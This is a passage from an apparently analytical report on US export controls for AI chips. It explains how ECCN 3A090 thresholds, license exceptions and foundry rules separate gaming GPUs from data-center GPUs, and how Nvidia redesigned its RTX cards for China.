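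BIS responded in January 2025 by adding a measure that a foundry can check, the chip's transistor count. It told foundries and packaging firms to presume that a chip made with an advanced process falls under paragraph a and is for data centers. The presumption can be overcome if an approved or authorized designer attests to the chip's TPP and performance density, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A foundry can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, a 300-square-millimeter die reaches the limit. To allow for progress, BIS set the limit to rise in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

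The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, kept the presumption but left designers in countries that face a license requirement with fewer ways to overcome it. A foundry cannot use transistor counts to tell gaming chips from data center chips. The RTX 5090, a gaming chip, has about 92 billion transistors, more than the H100's 80 billion, so its foundry has to rely on Nvidia's attestation.

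### What a theoretical peak leaves out

No chip sustains its peak speed on real work. How far it falls short depends on software, the links between chips and, above all, memory, none of which affects TPP.

The H20 is the clearest case of a chip whose TPP was a reasonable guide to its value for training but a poor one for inference. Its TPP is about a seventh of the H100's, but it reads from memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. If a language model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes, the H20 can generate at most 57 tokens (pieces of text) per second for a single user, and the H100 at most 48, because of the time needed to read the parameters. The H100 regains its advantage when serving many users at once, because each pass through the parameters then feeds many calculations. It is also much better for training.

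TPP can also rank a gaming card above a data center chip that is often better for running large models. The RTX 5090 scores nearly three times as high as the H20, but it has a third of the memory (32 gigabytes against 96) and less than half the memory bandwidth.

A threshold that counts only arithmetic becomes less informative over time, because arithmetic speed is growing faster than memory size and bandwidth, so memory limits more of what a chip can do. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's data center GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Over a decade, those rates would multiply arithmetic speed by more than 120 and memory bandwidth by about eight.

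### The limits on memory

BIS first addressed memory by controlling it as a separate product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. Exporters had to comply from December 31, 2024. The limit, in paragraph 3A090.c, is a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter:

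Memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth ÷ area of the package or stack

A stack that covers 100 square millimeters and supplies 800 gigabytes per second has a density of 8, four times the limit. The graphics memory in gaming cards is well below the limit. Each of the RTX 5090's 16 memory chips supplies 112 gigabytes per second from a package of about 170 square millimeters, for a density of about 0.7.

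The control keeps HBM from Chinese companies that want to build their own AI processors. It does not cover HBM packaged with a chip whose main function is processing, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which contains 96 gigabytes of HBM.

The government closed that gap by letter in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Such a letter binds the company that receives it but doesn't change the published entry, so another exporter reading ECCN 3A090 would not have learned that memory bandwidth now mattered. The government began granting licenses for the H20 that August.

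In January 2026, BIS added memory bandwidth to its published rules for finished processors, as one of the conditions for case-by-case review of exports to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the working memory of nearly all computers. The total includes HBM inside the package, graphics memory outside it, and any memory that the chip reaches over a link, unless the exporter has already counted that link as interconnect.

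BIS names two examples of chips below both limits. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is much closer to the limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's B200, from the following generation, exceeds both limits. Because a chip must be below both, a company can't make up for exceeding one limit by cutting the other quantity, as Nvidia did with the A800.

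Applicants must also meet conditions that have nothing to do with speed:

- American buyers must already be able to buy the chip, and exports must not delay their orders.
- The chip's total TPP exported to China and Macau must not exceed half of the total shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must have procedures to keep military users and other barred parties from gaining remote access.

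The change applies only to shipments from the United States. An application to send the same chip to China from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year.

The RTX 5090 is far below both limits, with a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, but its TPP still places it under paragraph a.

### How large a gap the thresholds create

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest Nvidia data center GPU on sale in the United States, the B300, with the fastest that Nvidia could export under each set of rules. Under the 2025 rules, the fastest exportable chip was the H20, and the B300's TPP was 23.6 times as high. After the government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers, the ratio fell to 3.54. The ratio would also be 3.54 under the 2022 rule, which did not require a license for the H800, a chip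 with the same TPP as the H200.

The gap in TPP per dollar was smaller and shrank less, from 5.16 to 2.57, so after the change a foreign buyer could get about twice as much TPP for the same money.

These ratios probably overstate the difference in practice. They imply a TPP of about 56,000 for the B300, which it reaches only with 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, its TPP is about 36,000, or 2.3 times the H200's, and its memory bandwidth is only about 1.7 times as high. Developers still do much of their training at 8 or 16 bits, so 2.3 is the better estimate for training. The 23.6 ratio is probably also too high for inference, because the H20's memory made it more useful for that work than its TPP implied.

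The comparison also assumes that the controls work and that no company outside their reach sells a comparable chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues judge the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese AI chip they considered. But they cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 percent in 2027. On those figures, China's shortage is more of quantity than of speed per chip, and a per-chip threshold does not measure quantity. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that any gap will last, citing Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading abroad during the Industrial Revolution. The precedent is loose because Britain's rivals did not have to copy a technology that was doubling in speed every year and a half.

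### Whether other governments use the same figures

TPP remains mainly an American measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its 2022 control as unilateral and said it would adopt a multilateral version if an international export control regime agreed on one. A year later, it said it would submit the controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members, including Russia, decide by consensus.

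The February 2025 text suggests that Wassenaar members had not agreed to the ECCN 3A090 control by then. BIS normally cites national security as a reason for controlling items on the Wassenaar list, but for 3A090 it cited only regional stability and anti-terrorism. Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in July 2025 for exports of high-performance AI chips of US origin, which supplements the US control rather than setting a separate standard.

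The United States can apply its threshold abroad without waiting for other governments. Under its foreign direct product rules, a chip made in another country can require an American license if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or tools. The threshold therefore applies to the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia, and to those of many foreign designers. A chip made entirely without American technology would be exempt, but the Bureau of Industry and Security considers it extremely difficult to make one that exceeds the threshold.

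## How the law separates a consumer GPU from a data center GPU

American export law classifies a fast graphics chip by its total processing performance (TPP) and by whether its maker designed or markets it for data centers. An exporter can calculate TPP from a specification sheet but has to judge the chip's purpose from its design and advertising. As a result, one card may need a license for export to China while another with the same die needs only a notice to the government, or nothing at all.

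### The exclusion in ECCN 3A090

The notes to ECCN 3A090 list graphics processors among the chips that the entry covers, but Note 2 to paragraphs a and b excludes most gaming chips. To be excluded, a chip must be "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and must also have a "total processing performance" below 4,800. For chips that are not for data centers but reach 4,800, the note refers exporters to two license exceptions, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA).

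This is the February 2025 wording. The November 2026 rule amended a different note, on foundries. The summaries by Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight describe no change to the exclusion.

The word "or" makes the condition about data centers strict. A chip loses the exclusion if it is designed for games but advertised for servers, or designed for servers but advertised only to gamers.

| Designed or marketed for data centers? | Speed and density | Result |
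|---|---|---|
| No | TPP below 4,800, at any density | Outside ECCN 3A090 |
| No | TPP of 4,800 or more | Paragraph a, but NAC or ACA may apply |
| Yes | Within the limits of paragraph b | Paragraph b, and NAC or ACA may apply |
| Yes | Within the limits of paragraph a, which start at a TPP of 1,600 if the density is high enough | Paragraph a, and neither exception applies |

Performance density therefore makes no difference to a gaming chip. BIS added it to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). Because of the exclusion, a buyer could still do this with small gaming chips.

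A chip outside ECCN 3A090 is still on the control list, usually under a lower entry, 3A991.p, which starts at only 8 trillion operations per second and exists mainly for anti-terrorism reasons. Exporters can send these chips to most of the world without a license, though embargoes and sanctions restrict sales to countries such as Iran and Russia. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security also made this entry and its counterpart for computers eligible for an existing license exception for consumer communication devices.

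Shops sell chips inside graphics cards and computers. ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain a 3A090 chip, and the October 2023 rule added matching "z" paragraphs to nine entries for products that the list already controlled on other grounds, such as encryption. According to the National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to American rules remains subject to them after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign board or server.

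### Different results for the same die

Nvidia uses the GB202 die in the GeForce RTX 5090 and RTX 5090D and in the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional card with 96 gigabytes of memory. The professional card comes in workstation and server editions. The server edition has no fans because the server's fans cool it. Its advertised speed of about 4,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits with sparsity gives a TPP of about 8,000.

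An older die, AD104, shows the effect of density better. Nvidia used it in the GeForce RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, and in the L4, a small server card.

| Card | Die | TPP | Performance density | Sold for data centers? | Result under ECCN 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090D | GB202 | 4,750 | 6.3 | No | Outside the entry |
| RTX 5090 | GB202 | 6,704 | 8.9 | No | Paragraph a; NAC or ACA may apply |
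| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | GB202 | about 8,000 | about 10.7 | Yes | Paragraph a; neither exception applies |
| RTX 4070 Ti | AD104 | about 2,560 | 8.7 | No | Outside the entry |
| L4 | AD104 | about 1,940 | 6.6 | Yes | Paragraph a; neither exception applies |

The L4 uses the same chip as the RTX 4070 Ti and is slower, but only the L4 needs a license for export to China. It falls under paragraph a because its performance density exceeds 5.92 and Nvidia sells it for servers. The L4 also has twice the memory (24 gigabytes against 12) and uses much less electricity, which matters in a server rack, but neither is a criterion in the entry.

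The RTX 5090 and the server edition, which both use the GB202 chip, also differ more in how the law treats them than in speed. The server card has about 20 percent more TPP. An exporter who wants to ship RTX 5090s to China can notify BIS and wait for an answer, but must apply for a license to ship the server card there.

That application could now receive case-by-case review, because the server card is far below BIS's January 2026 limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. But TSMC makes GB202 in Taiwan, so the cards would first have to be shipped to the United States, which the law firm Pillsbury notes is true of all chips made abroad.

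The workstation edition of the RTX PRO 6000 is harder to classify. It has its own fans, and Nvidia advertises it to engineers, film studios and AI developers who work at a desk. If BIS accepts that Nvidia neither designed nor markets it for data centers, the workstation edition qualifies for NAC and ACA, while the server edition, which has the same chip and amount of memory, does not. BIS could instead decide that Nvidia designed the chip itself for both workstations and data centers, which would rule out the exceptions for both editions.

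### The license exceptions NAC and ACA

The Bureau of Industry and Security created the NAC exception in October 2023 and at first used it for all the countries then subject to the chip controls. In April 2024, it moved the countries of lesser concern into a separate exception, ACA. Both exceptions cover the same products: fast chips that are not for data centers, and the slower data center chips in paragraph b.

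NAC applies to shipments to Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes China. It also applies to shipments anywhere else if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The exporter must normally have a written purchase order, and must notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) reports that the notice includes the chip's TPP, the parties to the transaction, and the shipment's volume and value.

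BIS can then clear the shipment or tell the exporter to apply for a license. NAC gives the government a chance to refuse a particular sale without processing a license application for every sale. A shipment of a few hundred cards to a chain of computer shops would look quite different in these notices from an order for 20,000 by a company with no retail business. NAC does not override separate restrictions on military users or on companies that the government has blacklisted.

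ACA requires no advance notice. It applies to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which the United States lists for national security and missile technology concerns, unless they are also in D:5 or in one of two groups of friendlier countries. Exporters cannot use it to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country.

NAC has been less useful for gaming cards than its terms suggest. Nvidia made slower versions of the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 for China even though the originals were eligible for the exception in principle. Companies have to plan production and advertising for retail sales months ahead, which is difficult with a 25-day wait and the risk of refusal. The exception probably suits a distributor selling to a single identified customer better than a company launching a product worldwide.

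### Where the exceptions apply after November 2026

The November 2026 rule ended several license exceptions, but NAC and ACA do not appear to be among them. The National Law Review, Holland & Knight and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) all list the same two as ended, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, which the AI Diffusion Rule had created in January 2025. NAC and ACA are older, so removing the Diffusion Rule would not by itself abolish them.

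The wording of NAC and ACA may have changed, however. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the Diffusion Rule had revised both exceptions. The 2026 rule may have undone those revisions. On May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to seek licenses for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau unless a listed exception was available, so some exceptions were still in use for those companies less than six months before the new rule.

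The table below shows how the rules apply to the three GB202 cards if NAC and ACA have their earlier scope. It leaves out embargoes, blacklisted buyers and the separate November 2026 control on large data centers that serve Chinese companies.

| Destination | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Macau | No license | NAC, with 25 days' notice | License: case-by-case review if the January 2026 conditions are met, otherwise a presumption of denial |
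| Countries in D:1 or D:4 that qualify for ACA | No license | ACA, without notice | License, with a presumption of approval |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | No license | Probably a license, unless the buyer is American-owned | License with case-by-case review, unless the buyer is American-owned |
| Most American allies | No license | No license, unless the buyer's parent is in Macau or a D:5 country | No license, with the same qualification |

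The entry for RTX 5090s going to the five newly added countries is the least certain. None of the five belongs to D:1, D:4 or D:5, so neither NAC nor ACA would cover them as previously worded. The National Law Review reports that most license exceptions are unavailable for these countries, though "several other specified exceptions" remain in some circumstances. An exporter would have to confirm that NAC or ACA is among those before relying on it.

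If neither is there, the 2026 rule is stricter on gaming cards sold to a shop in Singapore than the earlier rules were on the same cards sold to a shop in China. The Singapore shop's supplier would need a license, while the China shop's supplier could give notice and wait. The exemption for American-owned buyers would help a subsidiary of an American retailer, but its supplier would still have to file monthly reports listing the cards' TPP and quantity and the names of the buyers and their parent companies. BIS would have good reason to fix this, since it added the five countries because of diversion to places like China.

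Shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a license unless they fall under the exemption for preapproved entities, and license applications carry a presumption of approval, according to *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), an article published by Legal 500, a directory of law firms. By the article's count, covered chips need a license in about 45 countries whoever the buyer is, up from about 40.

An exporter also cannot use NAC or ACA if it knows that the cards will go to a data center above the new limit on computing power for Chinese companies, because that control allows no license exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise. RTX 5090s count toward the limit because they are 3A090 chips, but RTX 5090Ds do not because they are outside that entry.

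### Why the line is hard to draw

Neither the exclusion nor the entry sets out criteria for deciding whether a company designed a chip for data centers. The die gives little indication of its intended use. GB202 has no NVLink connections and uses graphics memory instead of HBM, which suits a gaming card, but Nvidia also offers the die for servers. If the exclusion depended on the design of the silicon, every GB202 card might count as a data center product. The exclusion makes more sense if it depends on the design of the finished product, including its memory, cooling and software.

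Marketing is easier to observe, but the seller controls it. Nvidia advertises GeForce cards for running language models and generating images on a personal computer, and gives their speed in AI TOPS. The exclusion permits this AI marketing because its condition concerns data centers. A company could therefore advertise every feature of a card that would appeal to a data center operator, as long as it did not mention data centers.

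The exclusion also does not specify whose marketing counts. Nvidia sells many of its gaming chips to other companies, which build the cards and choose the coolers. One of them could make a narrow card that blows hot air out the back of the case, so that several fit side by side, and advertise it to companies building AI servers, while Nvidia's own advertising stayed the same. An exporter of that card would have a weak claim to the exclusion, but exporters of ordinary cards with the same chip should not lose theirs.

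Online marketplaces rent out GeForce cards by the hour, including cards in professional data centers. This does not change how exporters classify the cards, because the exclusion depends on design and marketing, not use. If use counted, a card's legal status could change after it was sold, and a manufacturer could not know the status of its own product. But ignoring use means that a buyer can assemble a data center from parts that the law treats as consumer goods.

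Personal computers in which the GPU and main processor share a large memory pose a different difficulty, because the GPU can use far more memory than a gaming card has. Apple's 2025 Mac Studio desktop came with up to 512 gigabytes, enough to run language models that would otherwise need a rack of gaming cards. Its TPP is only around 1,000, below every limit in ECCN 3A090, so 3A090 doesn't cover it, whatever its purpose.

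Nvidia's DGX Spark, a desktop computer the size of a thick paperback, is harder to classify. It has 128 gigabytes of shared memory and a TPP of about 2,000. Nvidia sells it under the same brand as its data center systems and advertises it to developers who will later move their models to a data center. Owners can also link two of them with a fast network cable. It still belongs outside the entry if BIS looks at where Nvidia expects customers to put it, which is on a desk. The answer would be less clear if BIS looked at who buys it and for what work. A data center chip with a TPP of 2,000 falls under the entry if its density is 3.2 or more.

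### Nvidia's driver license

Nvidia distinguished between the two markets long before BIS did. At the end of 2017, it added a clause to the license for its GeForce driver software. Under this clause, the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing (cryptocurrency mining). Nvidia explained that it had not designed GeForce cards to run around the clock in crowded racks, and said it did not intend to stop researchers from using them for work below data center scale.

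Nvidia also had a commercial reason, because its data center cards cost several times as much as gaming cards with similar arithmetic speed, and companies had begun to buy the cheaper ones. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, while the RTX PRO 6000 has sold for more than $8,000. As long as that difference lasts, Nvidia earns less when a data center buys gaming cards instead, so it has an incentive to market the two lines separately. That incentive makes the legal test more reliable for Nvidia than for a company that sold only one kind of card.

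The driver license clause supports the argument that Nvidia does not market GeForce cards for data centers, but as part of a private contract it does not determine a card's export classification. An operator who breaks it risks a dispute with Nvidia, not a penalty from BIS. The clause also applies only to the software, not the card, and the 2017 version did not define a data center. Nvidia has since published part of its Linux driver as open source, though the components that AI programs rely on remain proprietary. The license is unlikely to do much to deter a buyer in China who is already willing to smuggle chips.

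### The case for a purely technical test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its general reasons in the October 2023 rule, saying it wanted to avoid undermining American technology companies or interfering unduly with ordinary trade. Companies had complained that the 2022 controls were so complex that only a few specialists understood them, and that others would "over-comply" by refusing lawful sales. One commenter estimated that tens of millions of components, software products and other items needed checking. BIS disputed that the rules were so hard to understand, but agreed to simplify them and make them more focused.

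The exclusion serves that aim. If BIS deleted it and applied the same thresholds to every chip, paragraph a would cover the GeForce RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card that launched at $549, along with the H100. The RTX 5070 has a TPP of about 1,980 and a die of 263 square millimeters, which gives it a performance density of about 7.5. Exporters would have to calculate die areas for ordinary gaming cards, and BIS would receive notices or applications for products that households buy in large numbers.

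A technical test would still have advantages. Two exporters with the same specification sheet would classify the chip the same way, and a company could not change the classification by rewriting its website. Customs officers could check the classification by testing a card. Other governments could also adopt the test more easily, because they would not have to agree on what counts as marketing.

Finding a specification that separates the two kinds of card is difficult. Among cards built on the GB202 chip, a limit on memory bandwidth would catch the consumer RTX 5090 before the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, because the RTX 5090 has about 12 percent more bandwidth. Neither card has NVLink, so a limit on interconnect would miss both. Memory size works better, since the RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes and the server card has 96. For example, a limit of 48 gigabytes for chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more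 would cover the server card but not the RTX 5090.

That limit would also have drawbacks. It would cover the DGX Spark but not the L4. Workshops in China have replaced the memory on RTX 4090s, doubling it from 24 to 48 gigabytes, so a card could exceed the limit after export. Memory in personal computers will also grow, so BIS would have to keep raising the limit, as officials had to do with MTOPS.

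A combined test looks more workable than either extreme. BIS could keep the exclusion for chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 but withdraw it from those with more than a certain amount of memory, however they are marketed. The maker's purpose would then matter only for cards whose specifications were ambiguous. Other technical features could separate consumer cards from data center cards more clearly if manufacturers built them in.

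### The presumption for chips leaving a foundry

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already stopped relying on a designer's word about what a chip is for when a foundry makes the chip. In late 2024, analysts found silicon made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors, although American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business with Huawei. BIS introduced its presumption about advanced chips in January 2025.

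Morrison Foerster explains that the presumption covers a chip's purpose as well as its performance. Otherwise, a designer could tell the foundry that its order was for gaming chips with a TPP of 4,700. The foundry would have no advertising to check, because the product would not yet exist.

A foundry can overcome the presumption with an attestation from an approved or authorized designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained in an April 2026 rule that companies apply to it to join the approved list. Authorized designers only have to meet set criteria. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, an approved packaging company (one that cuts up finished wafers and mounts the dies) can vouch for the finished chip, mainly by confirming that its transistor count is below the limit.

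Nvidia and AMD were on the first list of approved designers in January 2025, so TSMC can accept their word that a die is for gaming cards. The exclusion relies on the seller's word elsewhere too, but here BIS lets TSMC rely only on companies that it has vetted or that meet its criteria.

Under the November 2026 rule, according to the National Law Review, the transistor count no longer helps if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly added countries. The designer generally has to be approved or authorized. If it is neither, a foundry or packaging company needs a license to ship that designer's paragraph (a) chips to any destination. Holland & Knight adds that only designers based in Taiwan or in two country groups made up mostly of American allies can be authorized. Israeli companies cannot, so they face immediate disruption unless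 BIS has already approved them.

These changes affect Chinese companies that want to make gaming GPUs. The chip in Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5060, an inexpensive gaming card, has about 22 billion transistors. A Chinese designer with a similar chip could previously have relied on the 30 billion transistor limit, provided that an eligible company outside China packaged the chip and confirmed the count. Now the designer needs BIS's approval, or its foundry needs a license, even if the chip is slow enough that Nvidia could sell an equivalent card in China without a license.

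One such company, Moore Threads, which sells gaming cards as well as AI processors, had lost access to foundries earlier. Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023) reports that BIS put it and another Chinese chip developer on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers, alongside the October 2023 rules.

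## How Nvidia redesigned its consumer GPUs for China

An exporter can ship a gaming card whose total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800 to China without a license. Since 2023, Nvidia has designed the GeForce RTX 4090D, RTX 5090D and RTX 5090D V2 to stay under that limit. Each closely copies a card that Nvidia sells elsewhere, so comparing the two shows what Nvidia cut to comply.

### The RTX 4090D

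The RTX 4090 went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, or 12,999 yuan in China. The first American chip controls did not cover it, but the revised rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security did from November 2023. Chinese shops sold their remaining stock at prices well above 12,999 yuan.

Nvidia announced the RTX 4090D on December 28, 2023, about ten weeks after BIS announced the rule, and priced it at 12,999 yuan, the same as the RTX 4090. The new card has the same memory but 14,592 cores instead of 16,384, which lowers its TPP by 11 percent. A cut of just over 9 percent would have been enough to get under the rule's threshold.

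Nvidia removed the cores by switching off whole blocks of the chip. Each block contains both the units that render game graphics and the matrix units that AI programs use, so games also ran slower. Nvidia put that slowdown at about 5 percent. Chinese reviewers measured a similar slowdown in games and one closer to 10 percent in AI work.

### The RTX 5090D

Nvidia's next card, the RTX 5090D, avoided most of the loss in games. It went on sale in January 2025 for 16,499 yuan, with the same 21,760 cores and 32 gigabytes of memory as the RTX 5090. Nvidia slowed only its matrix arithmetic, by 29 percent when 28 percent would have been enough. Reviewers found almost no difference between the two cards in games.

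How much slower the RTX 5090D is at AI work depends on the task. When a language model reads a long prompt, arithmetic usually limits its speed, so the RTX 5090D can be up to 29 percent slower than the RTX 5090. The card should lose very little speed when the model writes an answer for a single user, because that task depends mainly on memory speed, which is the same on both cards.

Sales did not last long. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*, from July 2025, relays a report, unconfirmed by Nvidia, that the company had told its card manufacturers to cancel outstanding orders and stop shipments. The report became more believable in August, when Nvidia introduced a replacement.

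### The RTX 5090D V2 and the 1.4-terabyte limit

The RTX 5090D V2 kept the earlier card's cores, its limit on matrix arithmetic and its price of 16,499 yuan. Nvidia cut the memory from 32 to 24 gigabytes and narrowed the connection between memory and processor from 512 to 384 bits, which reduced bandwidth from 1.79 to 1.34 terabytes per second. Early Chinese tests again found only a small loss of performance in games.

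Both memory cuts matter for AI. If a language model's parameters take up 20 gigabytes, the RTX 5090D can generate at most about 90 tokens per second for a single user, and the V2 at most 67. A 28-gigabyte model fits on the RTX 5090D but not on the V2.

| Card | On sale in China | Launch price (yuan) | Cut in AI arithmetic | Memory | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 12,999 | None | 24 GB | 1,008 |
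| RTX 4090D | January 2024 | 12,999 | 11% from the RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090D | January 2025 | 16,499 | 29% from the RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090D V2 | August 2025 | 16,499 | 29% from the RTX 5090 | 24 GB | 1,344 |

SlashGear attributes the memory cuts to a new American limit on memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes per second. BIS's February 2025 text of ECCN 3A090 contains no such limit. In January, BIS (2026) published a memory bandwidth limit of 6.5 terabytes per second, which affects only the review of license applications.

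The 1.4-terabyte figure probably comes from private letters that the government sent to chip makers in April 2025. The best public evidence is second-hand. The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, which relays a Financial Times report from that month, gives the figures that Intel passed on to its customers. A chip would need a license if it reached any of these:

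- 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

The RTX 5090D exceeds the first and third figures. Its memory supplies 1,792 gigabytes per second, and its expansion slot adds about 128. The V2 is below all three, with a total of about 1,470. The RTX 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia designed for China in the same months, reportedly has a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second. The fact that both products fall just below the same figure is good evidence that Nvidia designed them to stay under it.

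However, Nvidia didn't mention the 1,400 figure in its disclosure to investors. It gave the H20's memory bandwidth as the benchmark, which is more than twice the RTX 5090D's.

### How much the redesigns cost an AI buyer

A company that splits its work into independent jobs could make up for these cuts by buying more cards. About 112 RTX 4090Ds match 100 RTX 4090s in peak arithmetic performance, and about 141 RTX 5090Ds match 100 RTX 5090s. It takes 133 RTX 5090D V2s to match 100 RTX 5090s in memory size and bandwidth. The company would spend between a tenth and two-fifths more on cards, plus the cost of extra electricity and servers. The penalty is larger for work that has to run across many cards at once, because gaming cards exchange data slowly.

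Nvidia set the V2's TPP just below the limit of 4,800. *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a V2 that the Chinese card maker Colorful designed for overclocking, or running a chip faster than its rated speed. If the card's cap on matrix arithmetic rises with the clock speed, an owner could exceed the TPP limit by raising the clock about 1 percent. This would not change the card's legal classification, because exporters calculate TPP from the maker's figures.

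### What happened to prices

By late 2026, the RTX 5090 was selling in Hong Kong for about three times its American launch price of $1,999. SMM's *Hong Kong, China 5090 price concessions widen to $300, transactions weaken* reports that sellers there were asking $6,200 in mid-September and accepting $5,900 to $6,000. SMM, a market data company, collects prices from dealers, so its figures are a reasonable guide to that market but don't show how many cards were sold.

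In Huaqiangbei, Shenzhen's electronics district, the price passed 60,000 yuan (about $8,990) in October and then fell to about 50,000, according to Mint's *Chinese traders stay confident of Nvidia GPU supply despite Jensen Huang scandal*, which summarizes South China Morning Post interviews with traders. The traders had an interest in sounding calm about supply, though they admitted that prices were falling.

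Export controls explain only a small part of the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* found three third-party resellers offering the RTX 5090 in October, none for less than $7,199. The Shenzhen price after the October peak, 50,000 yuan, is about $7,500 at Mint's exchange rate. The two prices come from different weeks, but they suggest that a buyer in Shenzhen was by then paying only slightly more than an American.

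Prices also rose for cards that the controls have never covered. The RTX 5060, a cheap card with performance far below every American limit, launched in China at about 2,500 yuan, later sold for around 4,000 in Huaqiangbei, and then fell to between 3,400 and 3,700. The cost of memory is a more likely cause than the controls. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA & AMD Graphics Card Prices See Massive Increase in China*, attributes an earlier round of increases in July to the rising cost of graphics memory.

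Rumors among traders that Nvidia might slow production of gaming cards to make more chips for businesses added to the October spike. Tom's Hardware also relayed a report that the company had stopped making the RTX 5090. The price fell after Nvidia denied that it would slow consumer production. One Huaqiangbei trader with more than 20 years in the market called the price movements pure speculation.

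Shops and traders stockpiled cards, but not only because of export rules. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites news reports that Chinese resellers were hoarding cards suited to AI. Mujtaba found that shops were stockpiling in July 2026 because they expected memory prices to rise. None of these sources gives the number of cards stockpiled. IAPS estimates how many a determined buyer could collect over a decade, but that figure comes from a simulation.

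### Workshops that refit gaming cards

Some Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards for AI. They replace the memory chips to increase capacity, or fit a slimmer cooler so that several cards fit in a server. IAPS learned of this from news reports, but GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) offers stronger evidence. Its reporters, who normally review computer hardware, traveled around Asia and met middlemen, users and repairers. They found independent shops salvaging components from dead boards and modifying cards by hand. They showed that the trade exists and that some of its workers are highly skilled, but not how large it is.

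Refitting the V2 with more memory can undo part of what Nvidia cut. Mujtaba's *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2* mentions reports that AI companies were doubling the card's memory to 48 gigabytes, which is more than an unmodified RTX 5090 has, but it names no company and gives no numbers. Even if the reports are accurate, larger memory chips would let the V2 hold a larger model without increasing its memory bandwidth, which would still be only three-quarters of the RTX 5090's.

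The most ambitious refit on offer, and the most doubtful, is an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes of memory, which a seller on Alibaba advertised in September 2026 for about $3,900. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*, that was 65 percent of the cost of an ordinary RTX 5090. A Russian news item, *GeForce RTX 5090 с 96 ГБ памяти начали продавать в Китае* (Dexter, 2026), also lists refits of the RTX 4090 to 48 gigabytes and the RTX 5080 to 32.

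A workshop would normally have to buy the original card, add 64 gigabytes of memory during a shortage, and pay for labor, which it could hardly do for less than the price of the original card. The seller may have had a supply of salvaged processors or advertised a low price to attract inquiries. An advertisement is not evidence that the card works or that anyone has bought one.

### How many cards AI companies bought

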